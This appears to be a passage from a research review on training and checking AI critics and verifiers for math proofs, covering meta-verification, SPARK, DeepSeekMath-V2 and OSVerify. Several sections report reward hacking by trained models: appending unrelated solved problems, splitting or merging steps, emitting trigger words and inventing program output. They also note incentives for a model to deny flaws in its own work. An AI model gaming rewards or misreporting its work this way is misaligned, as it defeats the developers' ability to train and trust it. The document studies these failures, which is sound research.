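A critique that matches three of five points and omits two scores 0.75. If it misstates one of those two instead of omitting it, it scores 0.67, so getting a point wrong lowers the score more than leaving it out. But the checker compares the critique only with the listed points, so an invented fault unrelated to any of them doesn't lower the score.

A judge receives a reward of 0 for a wrong choice and 1 plus a multiple of q for a right one. A right choice with worthless reasons therefore still receives 1, whereas in *R-Align* it receives 0. If the judge chooses wrongly in every attempt at a comparison, it revises one critique using the key points, without being told the right answer.

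To isolate the effect of rewarding critiques, Li and colleagues removed the critique term q from the reward and kept the rest of the method. On HelpSteer3, the share of correct choices that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%, while accuracy fell by only one point. GPT-5.5 assessed reliability by comparing the judge's critiques with human ones.

Their results also do not replicate one of the earlier findings. A judge trained on rationale consistency scored no better across seven benchmarks than one trained on verdicts alone (65.9 for both with one base model, and 66.6 against 67.4 with another). Training on rationale consistency requires human critiques, so that judge had only 12,000 examples, while the verdict-only judge had all 60,000. The comparison suggests that many verdict labels can be as useful as a smaller number of human critiques, at least for accuracy.

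### Rules, corrections and second critiques

Mathematics offers ways to reward a critique without comparing it with a human one. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, had a model solve a problem, criticise its solution and write several corrections. The critique's reward is

$$\frac{m}{n} + h$$

where m of the n corrections reach the right answer, and h is −1 for a critique that breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. A critique breaks the rule if it alleges a fault in a solution whose answer is right, or finds no fault in one whose answer is wrong.

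The rule can't show whether the reasons given for rejecting a wrong solution are correct. The false critique of step 3 in the sample solution, which claimed that "8 − 10 equals 2", would score 0.625 if five of eight corrections still reached x = 6. The rule can also penalize a true objection when a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step.

Removing the reward for critiques lowered the accuracy of the corrected answers from 78.4% to 73.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68.8% to 64.2% for a DeepSeek model. These figures don't show whether the reward made the critiques more accurate. The penalty didn't reliably protect correct answers. Self-critique changed 6.4% of Qwen's answers from right to wrong, a higher rate than with any of the four other training methods that Bao and colleagues tested. For the DeepSeek model, the rate was 3.0%, the lowest of the five methods.

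Yang and colleagues improved the example critiques instead of the reward. For each step, a large model wrote a critique and then a critique of that critique, which either checked the step in another way or looked for flaws in the first critique. The researchers sampled the second critique 16 times, picked one whose verdict matched the human label, and merged it with the first into a single text. In the final set of about 27,800 step critiques, the second critique had reversed a wrong verdict in about 1,300 cases, or 5%, and in 14% of the cases where people had marked the step as wrong.

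Fine-tuning on 4,500 such solutions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 34.1 to 54.1 across six test sets, four of them from ProcessBench. Reinforcement learning with a verdict-only reward then raised it to 67.1. So verdict-only training can improve verdicts when it follows good examples, but neither stage included a check on whether the reasons were true.

In the published case study, step 3 of a solution for the remainder of 2⁸ divided by 5 states that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². This fails for n = 0, where 1 × 2 is 2 but the remainder of 2² is 4. The trained critic misses this error and calls the pattern correct. It also objects that step 3 gives the wrong remainder for 2⁸, though the step doesn't mention that remainder. Despite this objection, it labels the step correct.

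Yang and colleagues tested whether the critiques were useful by having another copy of the base model use them to revise its solutions to MATH-500 problems. The trained critic's feedback raised accuracy from 74.0% to 77.2%, while feedback from the untrained model lowered it to 72.2%. Feedback from a reasoning model raised it to 80.0%, but that model often worked out the answer and revealed it in the critique. Rewarding a critic for successful corrections could encourage the same behaviour.

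### How well does rejecting after any objection work?

Pessimistic verification, which rejects a proof after any objection, needs no training. Huang and colleagues tested it along with a more efficient version called progressive verification, which checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. GPT-5-mini's results on 1,000 human-graded olympiad-level proofs are below, with the catch rate for a single review calculated from the published F1.

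| Method | Flawed proofs caught | Correct proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single review | about 66% | 8% | 0.77 |
| Progressive verification, up to 7 checks | 82% | 15% | 0.83 |

Only proofs with full marks counted as correct, but some of those turned out to contain errors. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the apparent false alarms and sorted the objections by hand.

| Verifier | Real critical error | Minor fault | Unwarranted objection |
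|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If the sample is typical, about half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms were labelling mistakes, and published false-alarm rates for strong verifiers are too high. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B's objections were unwarranted, so running it more often mainly raises the chance of an invented error. Huang and colleagues read only the rejections of proofs that the graders had passed, so some of the rejections counted as successes may also have rested on invented errors.

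The extra checks use many more tokens. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points on the 2025 olympiad when it answered directly, using the equivalent of 129,000 output tokens. Repeatedly revising its proofs until they passed twelve whole-proof reviews raised the score to 17 and used 1.31 million tokens. With progressive verification, it scored 22 and used 985,000 tokens. The olympiad had only six problems, so the difference in scores could be partly luck.

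### Which failures the methods address

| Method | Failure it mainly addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-verification | Invented errors, and scores that the critique doesn't justify | It gives little extra incentive to find missed errors |
| Rationale consistency | Vague or superficial reasons | False reasons at the end of the list cost nothing |
| Key points (*EnGRICH*) | Omitted or misstated reasons | Invented faults unrelated to the key points cost nothing |
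| Rules and corrections | Invented errors in correct solutions, and missed errors | A false reason can earn a reward if the model then solves the problem anyway |
| Critique of the critique (DeepCritic) | Shallow checks that miss errors | Right labels can hide false reasons |
| Pessimistic verification | Missed errors | Every extra review can add false alarms |

Training that discourages invented errors could complement repeated reviews by reducing how many correct proofs they reject. With a 5% false-alarm rate per review, eight independent reviews reject about 34% of correct proofs, compared with about 15% at a 2% rate. Kong and colleagues' system combines this kind of training with repeated reviews.

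None of these methods rewards faithfulness. A verifier could reject a proof because of its tone, then look for a real fault to report, and receive full reward for both the verdict and the critique. Its critiques would be more useful to a reader, but changing the tone of a proof could still change the verdict.

### Who checks the checker?

A meta-verifier is also a language model, so it can make the same mistakes as the verifier. It may accept a fluent but false critique or invent a fault in a sound one. A third model added to check the meta-verifier could make these mistakes too. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the same model ends up doing both verification and meta-verification, so errors in the two roles are unlikely to be independent.

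Shao and colleagues reply that reviewing a named fault is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. This is plausible for specific objections. Anyone can check the claim that "8 − 10 equals 2" with one subtraction, without reading the other steps. But a critique that reports no faults contains no specific claim to check, so confirming it means searching the whole proof again. Meta-verification is therefore better suited to catching invented errors than missed ones.

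Checking named faults may be easier but still difficult. In the earlier tests on preference judging, models assessed critiques much less accurately without a human critique for comparison, though reasons for preferences are harder to verify than reasons in mathematics. Kong and colleagues' 96.7% agreement also depended on having an expert's analysis for comparison. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier learned from expert scores, but it has no expert analysis of the proof to compare with.

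A checker that makes mistakes can still help. If 15% of critiques are bad, and the checker catches 80% of those and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones, only about 4% of the critiques that pass are bad. Training can erode this protection, because the verifier gets more reward for the kinds of false critique that the checker misses and may learn to write more of them. Developers would need new expert scores throughout training to notice the change.

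More levels of critique don't automatically help either. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) studies critiques of critiques and suggests that they help people partly because comparing two judgments is easier than making one from scratch. It recommends training models explicitly to find critical errors, rather than just adding up the judgments from lower levels.

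A check that doesn't rely on another model's opinion can end the regress. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains an image verifier to draw a box around each fault, so that a simple rule can compare the box with a reference. A step verifier could quote the line it objects to and give its own calculation, and a program could check both. This would catch the invented subtraction in the sample critique, but judging a disputed gap in a proof would still require someone who understands the argument.

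## What happens when flawed critics supply rewards and labels

A model trained on a verifier's verdicts learns to do whatever earns reward, even when the verdicts are wrong. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the harm depends less on how often the verifier is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat what triggers the errors. Most of this evidence comes from checkers of final answers and computer programs, not from step verifiers.

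### Error rates before training

Some checkers mostly reject correct answers, while others mostly accept wrong ones. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language model on the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones.

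False alarms can also cluster on hard problems. One verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A model trained on those verdicts would often get no credit for correct answers to the problems where it has most to learn.

### Random errors and consistent leniency

Suppose a model is learning to write proofs. At first, 50% of its proofs are correct, 10% wrongly skip a case with the words "the other case is similar", and 40% are wrong in other ways. Two verifiers each accept 90% of the correct proofs and 20% of the wrong ones. The first makes its mistakes at random, while the second accepts every proof that wrongly skips a case and rejects all the other wrong ones.

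| Proof | Average reward, random errors | Average reward, consistent leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, skips a case | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Wrong in another way | 0.2 | 0 |

If the verifier's errors are random, a wrong proof sometimes earns full reward, but correct proofs still earn 0.7 more on average. If the verifier is consistently lenient towards proofs that skip the case, those proofs earn more than correct ones. As the model learns to skip the case, the share of wrong proofs that the verifier accepts rises from 20% towards 100%. Both verifiers would have scored the same on a test before training.

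Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the random case for a simplified version of GRPO. The outcome depends on

$$J = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

which is how much more often the verifier accepts correct solutions than wrong ones. If J is positive, the model eventually learns as well as it would from a perfect verifier, but more slowly. If J is zero it learns nothing, and if J is negative it gets worse. Both verifiers in the example start with J = 0.7. The lenient one falls to −0.1 once every wrong proof skips the case, so its starting value is no guide to the outcome.

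On Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 has a J of about 0.12 for individual steps. If it missed errors at random, a model could still learn from it, though slowly. But Pandit and colleagues describe two errors that another weak verifier missed, and both were omissions, so a model trained with such a verifier could learn to leave things out.

### What training experiments found

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs. When they reversed every test result in a random 20% of groups, each made up of attempts at the same problem, the model's final score stayed within about one percentage point of its score with clean training. When they reversed 30% of groups, it lost about two points. The true losses could be somewhat larger, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points.

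Reversing the results for only 10% of individual attempts did more damage, lowering the peak score from 0.900 to 0.864. This is because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. Reversing a whole group trains the model in the wrong direction on one problem, which the other groups outweigh, but reversing single attempts corrupts the comparisons within many groups.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect verifier. The table gives their main findings, with percentages from Gupta and Joshi. Training without these faults reached 85.6%.

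| Fault in the verifier | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Learned more slowly, with similar final accuracy in most cases |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Learned much more slowly, after finding a way round the rule |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stopped improving early |
| Accepts close answers on one side only | Did worse still |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stopped at 64.3% |
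| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell to 0.6% |

The two words had different effects because each was associated with different behavior. A model that opened with "Certainly" still did the calculation, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. The reward with the one-sided fault initially accepted fewer wrong answers than the one with the two-sided fault but led to worse results, so a lower error rate before training didn't mean a safer reward.

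Even the verifier that at first rejected nearly every correct answer did less lasting harm, because false alarms withhold reward from good work without rewarding bad work. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other fooled the language detector by repeating English words.

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to the perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it on one training step in ten mostly fixed the cases where learning had stalled. Preventing a collapse required using it on every other step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

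These faults were artificial, but real verifiers have caused similar problems. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the program tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.871. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct work, so the smaller one's weakness was that it accepted incorrect work. Each result comes from a single run.

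Improving a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test can make it a worse reward. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small model to compare final answers with a key. It became more accurate on fixed examples, but the solver learned to exploit it during training. The solver's best average score was 55.6, compared with 57.3 with the original model as verifier. The solver did not exploit a classifier used as the reward. Text with no content can also sway language-model judges.

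Systematic errors don't always cause trouble. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied tests that miss some bugs in programs. The share of reward going to wrong programs didn't grow during training in any of three model families, and in one it shrank. The errors depended on the task, and the models apparently found no general way to trigger them.

The closest evidence on step checking is discouraging. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a model trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were reworded. In another test, scoring whole solutions with such a model reduced a small solver's accuracy on grade-school problems from 71% to 31%.

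### SPARK: a verifier trained by a verifier

In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used one verifier to label training data for other verifiers, which then supplied rewards. Neither stage needed human labels or an answer key.

1. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems.
2. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times. The majority decided the label for each step, and the researchers kept one critique whose labels all matched the majority.
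3. They fine-tuned three verifiers on about 63,000 examples, one giving only verdicts, one adding step labels and one adding explanations.
4. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve problems, using a verifier's final verdict as the reward.

Voting improved the labels. The explaining verifier scored 65.7 on ProcessBench when trained on majority-vote labels and 59.8 when trained on labels from single checks. It scored 63.2 when the labelling model had seen the correct final answer, which is a weak guide to errors in individual steps.

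But when most checks miss a certain kind of flaw, the majority vote will usually label it as correct in the training data, and the new verifier will learn to approve it.

The solver nevertheless did well:

| Reward | Solver's average on six test sets | Verifier's ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 34.5% | – |
| Answer key | 43.9% | – |
| Verifier that labels steps | 44.1% | 67.5 |
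| Verifier that also explains | 47.4% | 65.7 |

The explaining verifier was slightly worse at finding errors on the benchmark but gave a much better reward. Two of the test sets have only 30 problems each, and training with the verifier's reward beat training with the answer key by one problem on each. Averaged over 16 attempts, the lead was still 4 points on one and 7 on the other. The test sets check only final answers, so the gains don't show that the solver's steps became sounder.

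The choice of solver is another reason for caution. Gupta and Joshi report that in a different study the same Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, which can't have taught it any mathematics. Rahman and colleagues' solver didn't improve in their own random-reward control, so that effect doesn't explain their result.

### How the solver raised its reward without solving more

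Before Rahman and colleagues settled on a stable set-up, their solver exploited the reward in several ways.

In one case, the solver answered a question about walking speeds incorrectly, then added an easier, unrelated matrix multiplication and got that right. The verifier gave the whole response full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the rewards from both step-labelling verifiers reached their maximum, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell to nearly zero. The verifier that gave only a final verdict was not exploited this way until about step 400. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, prevented the exploit.

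**Splitting steps.** One version of the reward was

$$0.4 \times \frac{\text{steps marked correct}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \times \text{verdict}$$

A rejected solution with 17 good steps out of 19 earns a reward of 0.36. Splitting its easy steps until 37 out of 39 are good raises the reward to 0.38. GRPO can reinforce this small gain when the solutions it compares receive the same verdict. The solver learned to split steps this way, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39.

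**Merging steps.** Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The solver responded by putting its whole solution into one step.

Splitting and merging exploited the formula more than the critiques, and could have worked even if every step label had been correct. But longer solutions made the labels worse, because the verifier judged them poorly and marked few steps as wrong.

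The researchers also tried rewarding the solver for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, with no verifier. After 150 training steps, the solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Majority voting had worked well for labelling a fixed set of solutions, but it failed once the solver could influence the vote.

### Automatic labels in DeepSeekMath-V2

Whereas the majority decides each label in SPARK, Shao and colleagues let a minority of critiques condemn a proof, provided that further checks confirm the fault. Their procedure for labelling new proofs is:

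1. The verifier writes n independent critiques of the proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the model carries out m meta-verifications. The critique counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no critique reports a fault that survives this check, the proof gets full marks.
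5. Anything else is uncertain, and the researchers discard it or send it to experts.

This procedure suits flaws that are hard to notice. Suppose n is 16, k is 2 and all scores are 0 or 1. If each critique of a flawed proof has a 30% chance of finding the flaw and meta-verification confirms 90% of real flaws, the procedure labels about 95% of these proofs as flawed. If each critique of a correct proof has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw and meta-verification confirms 20% of those reports, the procedure labels only about 1% of correct proofs as flawed. Both figures assume that the critiques' errors are independent.

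If every critique misses the flaw, however, the proof gets full marks and becomes an example of correct work for the next verifier. Sending uncertain cases to experts doesn't help, because this case isn't marked as uncertain.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found good agreement with experts, but they give no agreement rate, sample size or breakdown by label, so their report doesn't show how many of the proofs with full marks were flawed. Experts could estimate that by grading a random sample of those proofs without seeing the critiques.

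Missed errors also affect what the proof writer learns about honesty. It has to criticise its own proof, and its reward is

$$0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{self-critique score}$$

The self-critique score depends on agreeing with the verifier and on passing meta-verification. If the verifier catches a fatal flaw, a writer that reports the flaw gets a reward of up to 0.24, and one that denies it gets nothing. If the verifier misses the flaw and passes the proof, a writer that reports the flaw gets 0.76, while one that marks the proof as perfect can get 1.

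There is good evidence that such errors didn't ruin the training. Experts gave the finished system's best proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition 118 points out of 120. Those proofs came from a large search with repeated checking, so the score doesn't show how reliable the labels were.

### Saving expert time

The same mistake has different consequences when a verifier screens work for people. A missed error wastes an expert's time, whereas a false alarm may discard a rare correct solution. Nie and colleagues therefore aim for one-sided verification, their term for rejecting as many wrong solutions as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

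The OSVerify system separates finding errors from confirming them. One model searches for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter. A second model, given the full solution, classifies each alleged error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious. The system rejects the solution if any single error receives enough "serious" votes.

Like meta-verification, this design assumes that judging whether an alleged error is real is easier than finding errors. Nie and colleagues tested this on research-level proofs. The same model's AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific alleged errors.

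The table shows the share of wrong solutions rejected with false alarms limited to 5%. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | Research-level proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over 16 reviews | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second model | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

If one Putnam solution in ten were correct, an expert would have to read about 6.8 solutions to find each correct one after filtering by voting, 3.8 after OSVerify and 2.0 after the trained version. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose each rejection threshold on the same solutions they used for testing. On new problems, the same threshold could reject more than 5% of correct solutions.

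Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all of them, and experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions held after corrections. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in those papers, so the number it missed is unknown.
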